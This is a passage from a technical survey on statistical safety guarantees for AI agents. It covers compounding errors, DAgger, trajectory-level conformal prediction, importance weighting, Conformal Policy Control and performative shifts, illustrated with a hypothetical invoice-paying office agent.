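The square comes from multiplying two bounds that are each proportional to $T$. Until its first disagreement with the expert, the agent is on the expert's path, where its error rate is known, so the chance that it ever leaves is at most $T\epsilon$, or 5% for 50 steps at a 0.1% error rate. Once it leaves, it can make at most $T$ errors in the rest of the episode. The product is 2.5 expected errors, twice the 1.25 in the worked case, where the first error comes about halfway through on average and leaves only half the steps for further errors. A sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues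 cite gives 1.23 with the same numbers, so quadratic growth does occur, though only in the worst case.

The theorem assumes more favorable conditions than a safety test provides. It counts every disagreement with the expert as an error, so a low error rate means that the agent rarely leaves the recorded path. A developer testing for harm counts only harmful actions, so an agent can have a low error rate and still disagree with the expert often. If it disagrees at 2% of steps, about 64% of its 50-step episodes leave the recorded path. The records contain no evidence about what it does afterwards, even if it proposed nothing harmful in any recorded situation. Reweighting the records by the agents' action probabilities can sometimes correct for this.

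Language-model agents depart especially easily from demonstrated trajectories. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that such an agent chooses its next action using its entire history, including its own earlier reasoning. So two agents can have different inputs at the next step even if they have left a set of files in the same state.

### How much one error raises the next

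Whether errors compound in practice depends on the model and the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needed no planning. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. At a constant error rate of 0.1% per step, with no way to correct mistakes, a model's chance of a perfect run would fall to one half after 693 steps. But accuracy per turn didn't stay constant. Without reasoning before each answer, even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of a perfect run fall below 50% within 15 turns.

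To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and other very large models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, so the length of the history couldn't explain the decline. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

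That is reassuring about one mechanism, although Cheng and colleagues' later results suggest that earlier mistakes still have some influence. The adding task also leaves out the effects of mistakes on the environment. A model that ignores its past mistakes still has to work without a file it deleted, or with a colleague it has misinformed. A developer therefore can't rule out compounding errors by showing that the model reasons well from a history that contains mistakes.

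### Collecting data under the agent's own behaviour

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the agent on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Let the agent act, perhaps with the expert taking over for some of the steps.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up.
4. Add those answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

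The agent thus learns what to do after its own mistakes, which rarely appear in a competent expert's records. The accompanying theorem replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the disagreement rate in situations that the agent reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can limit the damage to a single step, $u$ is 1, and $uT\epsilon$ is again 0.05 for 50 steps at a 0.1% disagreement rate. If the expert cannot repair the damage, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns.

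If every step after the first error fails, measuring on the agent's own runs would reveal the problem, because the error rate over all steps of those runs is 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to two small models that fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher model acted, and the researchers recorded what the teacher would have done either way. The teacher acted less often as training went on. The two students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, beating the best competing method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. That method also trained on the student's own runs, so the gains don't measure how much training on those runs helps.

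DAgger's guarantee concerns training and is hard to use as a safety bound. The guarantee is that after enough rounds, at least one of the trained agents does almost as well in the situations it reaches as the best single policy would have done on the collected data. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. Each round also changes the agent and the situations it reaches, so a developer who wants a bound on the final version still has to freeze it and run fresh episodes.

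### Coverage of a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction has the same gap between per-step and per-episode guarantees. Suppose the office agent produces a prediction set at every step. Li calls the *trajectory*, the full sequence of steps, covered if every set contains the true answer. With 90% coverage at each of $K$ steps, the union bound guarantees trajectory coverage of only $1-0.1K$, which is 70% for three steps and zero for ten.

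*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) measured the loss of coverage in a three-stage program that finds names in news text, links them to a database and assigns each a type. Conformal prediction applied separately at each stage covered all three stages in 86.5% of cases, against a target of 90%. With six stages, some of them synthetic, coverage fell to about 53%, the rate expected if each stage independently had a 90% chance of being covered.

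One repair is to divide the allowed error among the steps. For 90% coverage over 50 steps, each step then needs 99.8%, which takes at least 499 calibration cases per step and tends to produce large sets. Kotte's alternative uses one threshold for the whole run. If $s_t$ is the score of the true answer at step $t$, every set contains its true answer exactly when

$$\max_{t}s_t\le q.$$

The developer therefore records only the highest score in each calibration run. With 99 complete runs, the threshold $q$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 maxima. If the runs are exchangeable, so are their maxima, and the ordinary rank proof gives 90% coverage of the whole trajectory, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.

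The theorem is more convincing than Kotte's measurements, which fit it poorly. The method covered 96.4% of test cases with a target of 90%, but only 76.6% with a target of 80%. To use it, the developer also needs scores from every step of the same calibration runs. Li studies systems where the developer can't get them, for example because different vendors supply the parts. The union bound remains valid in those systems, but a tighter bound requires evidence about how often steps fail together. With three or more steps, even knowing exactly how often each pair fails together doesn't determine the risk for the trajectory.

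Li's experiments covered only two steps, in which language models classified network traffic and then identified the kind of attack. Average trajectory coverage was 92.7%, against a target of 90%. Combining steps correctly doesn't help if the runs come from a different source. When Li applied thresholds from one dataset to traffic from the other, the single-step sets never contained the true answer in any of the 12 comparisons. Almost all the sets were empty, although the models' top answers were right in up to 78% of cases.

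A developer who wants to explain a failure can also use the whole run as the unit. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* treats each recorded run as one case and produces a set of steps that contains the decisive mistake with a chosen probability. Some versions of the method return consecutive steps, which are easier for a person to review.

### Thresholds that change the agent's behaviour

If the office agent asks a colleague whenever a set contains several answers, its runs will include questions and replies that calibration runs without this rule did not. The developer can calibrate with the rule on, but this produces a new threshold, so the agent then asks in different cases.

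Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues studied this circular dependence in the car example. They predict the pedestrian's path, and their score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during a run. The conformal threshold is then a safety radius around the predicted path. A smaller radius lets the car drive closer, which changes how the pedestrian walks, so the radius may no longer be right. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data.

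The repair is to limit how far a change of policy can move the pedestrian. If $q_j$ is the radius from runs under the old policy, the radius for the new one is

$$q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert,$$

where the second factor is the largest change in the car's controls and $\beta$ is the furthest the pedestrian can move per unit of change. Suppose the old radius is 1.2 metres and the planned change can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres. A radius of 1.5 metres is then safe for the new policy before anyone has tried it. The car collects new runs, the developer recalibrates, and the process repeats. With a 10% error target and 95% confidence, each recalibration needs at least 150 runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this approach to teams of agents.

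The method suits robots better than the office agent. Physics limits how sharply a pedestrian can respond to a small change in a robot's speed, and engineers can estimate $\beta$. Nobody has a comparable limit for conversation, where changing one word of a request can turn a refusal into an approval.

### Models that read other agents' answers

When several language models work together, one model's answer becomes part of the next one's input. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how this affects a guarantee calibrated on models that answer alone. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) on multiple-choice questions from the public datasets ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. After calibration, they gave each model the same kind of questions along with an invented conversation in which other models gave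 their answers.

The table shows average coverage over three repetitions of the experiment, with one threshold shared by the four models.

| What the model saw | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Peers who all gave the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.3% |
| Peers who disagreed | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| Peers who all gave the right answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

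Only unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage. In one repetition, 19.8% of the questions lost coverage under that pressure and 3.2% gained it. In a wider test of six models on seven kinds of task, coverage fell to 69.8%.

With a separate threshold for each model, coverage when the others unanimously gave a wrong answer was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral, while Gemma's stayed at 90%. Qwen and Gemma had been about equally confident when answering alone, but the probability that Qwen assigned to the right answer fell by 0.75 on average, and Gemma's by only 0.15. Confidence when answering alone therefore didn't predict which model others would sway.

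Coverage also fell further on low-confidence questions than it did overall. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities, and its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. Coverage fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth of questions for which the right answer, without peers, had only just enough probability to stay in the set. A small average drop in that probability would be enough to push the right answer out of the set on many of these questions.

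Weighting the calibration questions by their likelihood ratios, as Tibshirani and colleagues do, doesn't help. The questions have the same distribution in calibration and deployment, so every weight is 1. The change is in the score that a model gives to the right answer to the same question.

A developer could instead define the input as the question plus the conversation, which would turn the change into a shift in inputs. But calibration data from solo answers contain no conversations, so no finite likelihood ratio exists. Even if the data included some, the developer would need to know how often each kind occurs in deployment. Hu and Su add that there is no fixed distribution to estimate if someone can choose the conversations after calibration.

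Calibrating on answers given under the same peer pressure restored the guarantee. Overall coverage returned to 90.0%, and coverage on the low-confidence questions rose to 84%. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options because recalibration made the threshold more lenient without making the models harder to sway.

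## Policies and inputs chosen with the help of the calibration data

Recalibrating requires new data from the changed conditions. A developer who caused the change can sometimes reuse the old data instead, because they know how they chose the new inputs or the new policy. But they often made that choice by looking at the same data, which complicates the reuse.

### Inputs proposed by a fitted model

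Suppose an engineer measures how brightly a few hundred proteins glow, fits a model to the measurements, and uses it to propose a new protein that should glow more brightly. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting change in inputs *feedback covariate shift*. The new input's distribution depends on the earlier data, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A protein's brightness doesn't depend on why the engineer picked it. The office agent's developer would cause a similar shift by training a model on past failures and using it to propose the next test requests.

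Neither ordinary conformal prediction nor the weights for a known shift cover this case, because the proposed protein depends on the measured ones.

The remedy again weights each case by the chance that it came last, if we know all the cases but not their order. Here that chance depends on what the model would have proposed if the engineer had fitted it to all the other cases.

Suppose the engineer picks proteins A and B at random and measures them, and the model fitted to those measurements proposes C with probability 0.6. A model fitted to B and C would have proposed A with probability 0.3, and one fitted to A and C would have proposed B with probability 0.1. Two of the six possible orderings end in each protein, so if random sampling picks all three proteins equally often, the weights for C, A and B are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The method then finds the threshold from the weighted scores, as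 before.

In general, the weight of case $i$ is

$$w_i\;\propto\;\frac{\tilde p(x_i;\,\text{all the other cases})}{p(x_i)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the original sample and $\tilde p(\cdot\,;D)$ is the distribution of proposals after the model has learned from data $D$. The engineer doesn't yet know C's brightness, and any model fitted to C depends on it. The method therefore repeats the calculation for every brightness that C might have, and keeps the values that fit well enough.

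Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this gives the promised coverage for any model, as long as the order of the data doesn't affect the design procedure and the procedure only chooses inputs that the original sampling could have produced.

They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein with known brightness. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they fitted a model to between 96 and 384 random variants and drew one designed protein. For blue fluorescence, coverage never exceeded 92.4% against a target of 90%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. But when the design procedure was strongly weighted toward high predictions and there was little training data, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness, so they were valid but gave no useful information.

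A developer with plenty of data can avoid most of this work by fitting the model on one part of the data and calibrating on another. The proposals then don't depend on the calibration cases, so the weights for a known shift are enough. Fannjiang and colleagues did this for proteins from a virus shell used in gene therapy, with 10,000 calibration cases. Coverage was very close to 90% at every setting, but at the most aggressive setting more than 17% of the designed proteins got an infinite interval.

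### A guarantee for any distribution, and its price

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends this reasoning to every joint distribution that has a probability density $f$. The weight of case $i$ becomes

$$w_i=\frac{\text{sum of } f \text{ over all orderings that end in case } i}{\text{sum of } f \text{ over all orderings}}.$$

With these weights, the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however strongly the cases depend on each other. If the cases are exchangeable, every ordering has the same density, so every weight is $1/(n+1)$.

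With 99 calibration cases and one new one, there are 100! orderings, or about $10^{158}$, so nobody can compute the general formula. The developer would also have to know how probable each ordering is relative to the others, and the main attraction of conformal prediction is that it normally doesn't require such knowledge. If a kind of request was impossible during calibration, the prediction set for it contains every answer, even when the weights are exact.

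The calculation becomes manageable when most of $f$ cancels. This happens when a system repeatedly chooses its own next input and the outcome for any given input follows a fixed distribution. The unknown outcome probabilities are then the same in every ordering, so they cancel and leave only the system's selection probabilities, which the developer knows. Five rounds of selection after 32 random cases still require on the order of 52 million terms. Using only the two latest rounds reduces this to about 1,300.

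With such approximations, coverage stayed on target through five rounds of protein design and through 70 steps in which a model chose which data to label next. Coverage fell below the target with both ordinary conformal prediction and the single-round method. The theorem applies only to exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation is experimental. When the predictor was a neural network, some intervals were again infinite. Limiting how strongly the system could favour particular inputs made them finite and kept coverage on target.

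### Judging a new policy by an old policy's episodes

A developer can also use old data to choose a policy. Suppose the office agent's developer has 3,000 episodes from the current version and wants to know how often a new version would do harm. *Importance weighting* multiplies the outcome of each recorded episode by its likelihood ratio, new policy over old. If tasks and responses stay the same, their probabilities cancel, and only the actions remain:

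$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen by then. The weighted average of the outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's harm rate. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a training method for language models, uses weights for a related purpose. Each training update can move the model's responses away from the data used to calibrate the scoring of those responses, so the method reweights that data.

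Suppose the old policy takes a risky action, such as paying an invoice without checking the sender, in 1% of episodes. The new policy takes it in 40% and is otherwise identical. On average, 30 of the 3,000 old episodes contain the action.

| Old episodes | Number | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the risky action | 30 | 0.40/0.01 = 40 | 1,200 | 48,000 |
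| Without it | 2,970 | 0.60/0.99 ≈ 0.606 | 1,800 | 1,091 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 3,000 | 49,091 |

The usual formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of fresh episodes that would give an equally precise estimate, is

$$\frac{(\text{sum of weights})^2}{\text{sum of squared weights}}=\frac{3{,}000^2}{49{,}091}\approx183.$$

So the 3,000 old episodes provide about as much information about the new policy as 183 fresh ones would. Only the 30 episodes with the risky action provide any evidence about that action's consequences.

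Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, show that the formula's derivation relies on so many approximations that they doubt it is even a reasonable estimate. A major flaw is that the formula ignores what the developer wants to measure. Suppose only the risky action can lead to harm, and none of the 30 episodes with it was harmful. The zero-failure bound limits harm after the risky action to 9.5%, so the new policy's harm rate is at most 0.40 × 9.5% = 3.8%. About 77 harmless episodes under the new policy would give the same bound. If harm can occur only *without* the risky action, the 2,970 harmless episodes without it limit the new policy's harm rate to 0.06%, a bound that would take about 4,950 harmless episodes under the new policy. The formula gives an effective sample size of 183 in both cases.

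Long episodes make the problem much worse, because the ratios multiply across steps. Suppose the agent chooses between two options at each of 50 steps. The old policy picks the first option half the time, and the new policy picks it 60% of the time. The effective sample size of 3,000 episodes is then about 420. At 70%, it is less than two. For this reason, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, consider importance weighting impractical for agents that act over many turns. The theory in *Importance Sampling* (2015) suggests that the required sample grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, which adds up over the steps of an episode. The same divergence appears in PAC-Bayes bounds.

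A language model chooses each token (a word or word fragment) separately, so even a single reply has a long product of ratios. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) explains that researchers usually weight each token separately during training to avoid the resulting instability. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that these weights adjust the probability of each action given the recorded history, but don't correct for the histories having come from the old policy. That may be good enough for training, but in a safety estimate it brings back the problem of measuring error rates on histories produced by a different policy.

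Another option is to cap the weights. This makes the estimate more stable but generally biases it, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out. If the developer caps the weight of 40 at 10, each harmful episode with the risky action counts for a quarter of what it should.

### Why the best-looking policy looks too good

Suppose the developer has 20 candidate policies. Each takes a different risky action in 40% of episodes, while the old policy took that action in 1%. Each of these actions causes harm one time in ten, so every candidate has a true harm rate of 4%. The estimate of each candidate's harm rate depends on about 30 old episodes, and each harmful episode among them adds 40/3,000, or 1.3 percentage points, to the estimate.

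On average, three of the 30 are harmful and the estimate is correct. But there is an 18% chance that at most one is harmful. If the estimates are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 candidates has an estimated harm rate of 1.3% or less. A developer who picks the candidate with the lowest estimate will therefore nearly always choose one whose estimated harm rate is at most a third of its true rate.

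This is the same selection problem as with the 100 system prompts, but importance weighting makes it worse. The candidates that differ most from the old policy have the fewest relevant episodes, so their estimates vary most and they are the most likely to look good by luck. Decision theorists call the general effect the *optimizer's curse*. Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes would correct the estimate, but this requires running it in a real environment, where an unsafe policy could cause the harm the developer wants to avoid.

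### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method has five steps:

1. Run a *safe policy*, one whose expected loss is already within the target $\alpha$, and record its actions and losses.
2. Use some of the records to train a more useful policy, by any method.
3. Combine the two policies by capping the likelihood ratio at a number $\beta$:
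$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big).$$
4. Start with a very small $\beta$, which gives the safe policy, and raise it gradually. At each value, use importance weighting on the remaining records to estimate the combined policy's loss, and include the next, unseen case at the worst possible loss. Stop at the last value before the estimate exceeds $\alpha$.
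5. Deploy the combined policy with that cap.

Limiting the weights alone would bias the estimate. Here the cap also changes the policy, so the weights describe what the agent will do.

Take the office agent again, with a target of 2%. Of the 30 old episodes with the risky action, suppose three were harmful, and no others were. If the combined policy takes the risky action in a share $s$ of episodes, each old episode with that action gets a weight of $100s$. The condition in step 4 is

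$$\frac{3\times100s+100s}{3{,}000+100s}\le0.02,$$

where the second $100s$ in the numerator is the worst-case charge for the next episode. The largest share that meets it is about 15%, which corresponds to a cap of about 10.7. The estimated harm rate is then 1.5%, and the charge for the unseen case brings it up to 2%.

The agent uses *rejection sampling* to act according to the combined policy. It drafts an action from the new policy, keeps it with probability $\min(1,\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{new}})$, and otherwise drafts another. In the example, it keeps every draft without the risky action and about 27% of those with it. A developer can change the target without retraining either policy.

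Because the search starts from the safe policy and stops at the first value that fails, it can't skip past a bad result to reach a more aggressive policy that looks good by luck. This limits the selection bias without removing it completely. The theorem states that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the cap when one case in the data replaces another. Most replacements involve two harmless episodes and hardly move the cap. But if two of the 30 risky episodes had been harmful instead of three, the cap would have been 15.1 instead of 10.7. The extra term can therefore matter when the cap depends on a few failures.

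Strict targets allow little change to the policy. With a target of 0.1% and no harm in any of the 3,000 old episodes, the worst-case term alone would limit the risky action to about 3% of episodes. The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks and calibration sets, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

### What the experiments tested

The first of the three main experiments used medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. However, this experiment tested an extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise with more caution. The data were exchangeable, and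 the policy did not change. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true, by comparing them with reference answers.

The second experiment did involve a change of policy. A model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The researchers labelled unusual records as likely to break an artificial constraint, so a model that looked for uncertain cases tended to choose these records. The method controlled the violation rate at a target of 20% while prediction errors fell, in some cases below those of the uncontrolled model. Each run began with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration, and lasted ten steps.

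In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Without control, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method kept this share lower, and some controlled runs produced slightly better designs than the uncontrolled run, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. However, the target share of invalid sequences in those runs was above 60%, which is too high a failure rate for any safety case.

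The policy-control experiments therefore support the mechanism, but only at failure rates hundreds of times higher than the office agent's 0.1%. None of the three experiments tested an agent that takes many actions in an environment that responds to it.

### The premises for an agent on the open internet

*Conformal Policy Control* requires a safe policy, known action probabilities and an environment that responds to actions as it did before. Suppose the office agent can also browse the web, write to strangers and make purchases.

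A safe policy is the easiest of these to provide. Prinster and colleagues accept any baseline whose risk is within the target, such as an earlier version of the agent. The developer still needs evidence that the risk is within the target, which again requires the zero-failure bound and its linking assumption. The safe policy must also sometimes take the kinds of actions the developer wants a new policy to take. An agent that refuses every purchase is safe, but its records contain no information about purchases, and no finite cap would allow one.

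A developer who runs the model and has kept the exact settings can get the action probabilities, because a language model computes a probability for every token. Outside testers often can't get them. Liu and colleagues treat the old policy's probabilities as unknown, since real records may come from a mixture of models, prompts and versions. They instead train a simulator of the environment on those records, but errors in the simulator can build up over an episode. An action's probability is also hard to compute when the model reasons before acting. The same purchase can follow from countless chains of thought, and its probability is the sum over all of them. The developer could count the reasoning as part of the action, but this would make the ratios vary far more.

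Even with known probabilities, rejection sampling doesn't easily extend to whole episodes, because an agent can't discard an episode in which it has already sent an email. It would have to apply the cap at each step, for example by discarding a draft email before sending it. If the ratio at every step is at most 1.1, the ratio for a 50-step episode can still reach $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The theorem also assumes a stable distribution of contexts, but after the first step the agent's contexts depend on its earlier actions. A developer with a realistic simulator could sample and reject whole simulated episodes, but this wouldn't make it possible to reject real ones.

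The premise about the environment is the least likely to hold on the open internet. Websites change their layouts and rules between calibration and deployment, and new scams appear. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating when the contexts begin to shift, or accepting some loss of the guarantee. The problem is harder when the environment changes because of the new policy, for example when fraudsters learn that the agent now pays more invoices without checking the sender. The response terms then no longer cancel, and the old records can't supply the missing ratio because they contain only responses to the old policy.

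## Deployments that change how people and other systems behave

When fraudsters learn that the agent pays more invoices unchecked and change what they submit, they cause a *performative shift*, a change in the deployment distribution that results from deploying the system. Honest suppliers may also cause one, for example by switching to the invoice format the agent pays fastest. The developer must measure these responses after release or find a limit on how large they can be.

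### From a system to the data it meets

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such reactions with a *distribution map*, which assigns to each system $f$ the distribution $D(f)$ of cases it receives in use. Conventional machine learning treats this distribution as fixed and external (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*), so $D(f)$ would be the same for every system.

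Suppose a bank predicts the share $\theta$ of its borrowers who will default, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. Higher interest pushes more borrowers into default, so the true default rate is $4\%+0.5\,\theta$. If the bank predicts 4%, it observes 6%. It retrains and predicts 6%, but observes 7%. It retrains again and predicts 7%, but observes 7.5%. With more retraining, the predictions approach 8%. When the bank predicts 8%, it observes 8%, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

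Perdomo and colleagues call such a system *performatively stable*. It has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$f^*\in\arg\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(f^*)}\big[\ell(f;z)\big].$$

"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution reacts weakly enough to changes in the system. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

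A stable system can still be a bad one. The prediction of 8% is accurate, but if the bank had predicted 0% and charged accordingly, only 4% of its borrowers would have defaulted. An office agent could similarly settle into a state where colleagues check nothing and harm is common, and retraining on data from that state might leave it there.

### How strongly the data react

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure the strength of the reaction by a number $L$, the *sensitivity*. For any two systems $f$ and $g$,

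$$\mathrm{TV}\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\le L\,d(f,g),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions and $d$ is a chosen distance between the systems. In the example above, two predictions one percentage point apart lead to default rates half a point apart, so $L=0.5$.

In their lending example, a bank gives a loan to every applicant whose credit score, between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold. Getting a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by $\lambda$. If the bank moves the threshold, the data change only for applicants whose loan decision changes, so the distance is at most $\lambda$ times the share of such applicants. That share depends on how densely the scores cluster around the threshold. If the density never exceeds $B$, then $L=\lambda B$.

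For example, if $\lambda=0.2$ and $B=2$, then $L=0.4$. Moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 flips at most 10% of decisions and changes the distribution by at most 0.02. If many more applicants had scores near the threshold, so that $B=6$, $L$ would be 1.2. When applicants can alter their own data to get a better decision, $L$ also rises as the alterations get easier.

$L$ depends on the units. If the scores ran from 0 to 100, $L$ would be 100 times smaller even though the borrowers behaved the same way. Comparing $L$ with 1 therefore makes sense only if the distance between systems is measured on a suitable scale. The scale is suitable in the interest-rate example, where the system is a predicted probability and the data are yes-or-no outcomes. For more general models, one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's methods multiplies $L$ by a factor for how far retraining moves the system when the data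 change, and requires the product to be below 1. To apply the theory to the office agent, a developer would first have to define a distance between two versions of the agent.

### Why there is no useful guarantee at a sensitivity of 1

If the default rate at the bank that sets interest by predicted defaults is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction, each round of retraining raises the prediction by 0.1 points until it reaches a ceiling of 99.9%. If the rate is instead always 0.1 points below the prediction, retraining lowers the prediction to a floor of 0.1%. Both environments have $L=1$, and their default rates differ by at most 0.2 points at any prediction, but retraining moves the predictions to opposite extremes.

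If the bank wants prediction sets with 90% coverage at the stable point, the only informative set is {default} in the rising environment and {repay} in the falling one. However much data the bank plans to collect, Mahrous and Di Pietro can make the steps so small that the bank can't reliably tell from the data which environment it is in. Any procedure must then either fail in one of them or return {default, repay}, which excludes nothing. The same argument covers every $L$ above 1, because an environment with sensitivity 1 also satisfies any looser limit.

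This rules out a guarantee for *all* environments with $L\ge1$, but some are still manageable. For example, if defaults rose by four points in every round, the bank would soon notice. The result also concerns prediction sets rather than probabilities. Perdomo proved in 2025 that predicted probabilities can always match the observed frequencies across many subgroups, however strong the reaction to the predictions. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that this doesn't contradict their result. A correct prediction of 50%, for instance, gives no reason to exclude either answer.

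### The cost in data below 1

When $L$ is below 1, retraining can settle, but small differences grow along the way. For example, two banks might have default rates of $4\%+L\theta$ and $5\%+L\theta$, where $\theta$ is the predicted default rate. For the same prediction, their rates are one percentage point apart. The rates are stable when each bank's prediction equals its actual default rate, which happens at $4\%/(1-L)$ and $5\%/(1-L)$, a gap of $1/(1-L)$ percentage points.

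| Sensitivity $L$ | Stable default rates | Difference | Data needed, relative to $L=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% and 5% | 1 point | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8% and 10% | 2 points | 4 |
| 0.9 | 40% and 50% | 10 points | 100 |

To estimate the stable rate to within one point at $L=0.9$, the bank must estimate the rate at a given prediction to within 0.1 points. Ten times the precision requires 100 times the data, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In general, the amount of data needed grows as $1/(1-L)^2$.

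Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no informative procedure can do better than this in the worst case. Their retraining method matches this limit if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, a condition that large neural networks don't meet. Their more general method can need $1/(1-L)^3$ times the data, a factor of 1,000 at $L=0.9$. In simulations with $L$ up to 0.7, the line they fitted to the results rises from about 200 cases at $L=0$ to about 1,290 at $L=0.7$. The increase is sixfold rather than the predicted elevenfold because part of the requirement didn't depend on $L$. The hundredfold increase at $L=0.9$ is a theoretical prediction that the simulations didn't test.

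They recommend estimating $L$ from small trial deployments. If $L$ is 1 or more, the developer should weaken the reaction instead of collecting more data, for example by limiting how strongly the predictions affect decisions. Weakening the reaction can also help when $L$ is below 1, since cutting it from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the data requirement 25-fold. But $L$ is a limit over all pairs of systems, and a trial that compares two versions of an agent shows only how much the data changed between those two, so an untested pair could produce a much stronger reaction.

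### Calibrating after freezing the system

Both results concern the stable point that retraining approaches. A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the system, deploying it, and calibrating on fresh cases collected from that deployment. Ordinary split conformal prediction then gives the promised coverage for further cases from the same distribution. This is the first step of Mahrous and Di Pietro's main proof. It doesn't use $L$, and the coverage holds however strongly people react to the system, provided that the calibration cases already include the reaction.

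$L$ matters when the developer applies the calibration to a different system. If the frozen system is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the stable one, the stable system's coverage is at least $1-\alpha-L\varepsilon$. The same reasoning limits how much coverage can be lost by using data from a previous version. If $L=0.5$ and the versions are 0.04 apart, a 90% guarantee falls to 88%.

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested both approaches on real credit records with simulated manipulation by applicants. When they calibrated on the historical, unmanipulated records, coverage fell well below the 90% target as manipulation grew stronger. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals noticeably wider.

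Fresh calibration requires the developer to expose real people to the system before having the guarantee. A small trial may also provoke a weaker reaction than a full release, since fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that 50 people use. Reactions also take time to develop. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a version of the framework in which tomorrow's distribution depends on today's as well as on the deployed model. Colleagues who have worked with the office agent for a year may check it less than they did in its first month, even if the agent hasn't changed, and calibration data from the first month would not reflect that.

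### Lowering caution in steps

A calibrated threshold can change people's behaviour. If it determines which payments an employee reviews, the employee's colleagues may adapt to the amount of review, so calibrating the threshold changes the data. To address this, *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a safe setting and gradually lowers the level of caution.

Let $\lambda$ run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that an employee reviews every payment, and let the loss be 1 if a harmful payment goes through without review. The developer collects cases at the current setting $\lambda_{\text{old}}$, and then moves to the lowest $\lambda$ for which

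$$\hat R(\lambda_{\text{old}},\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda)\le\alpha.$$

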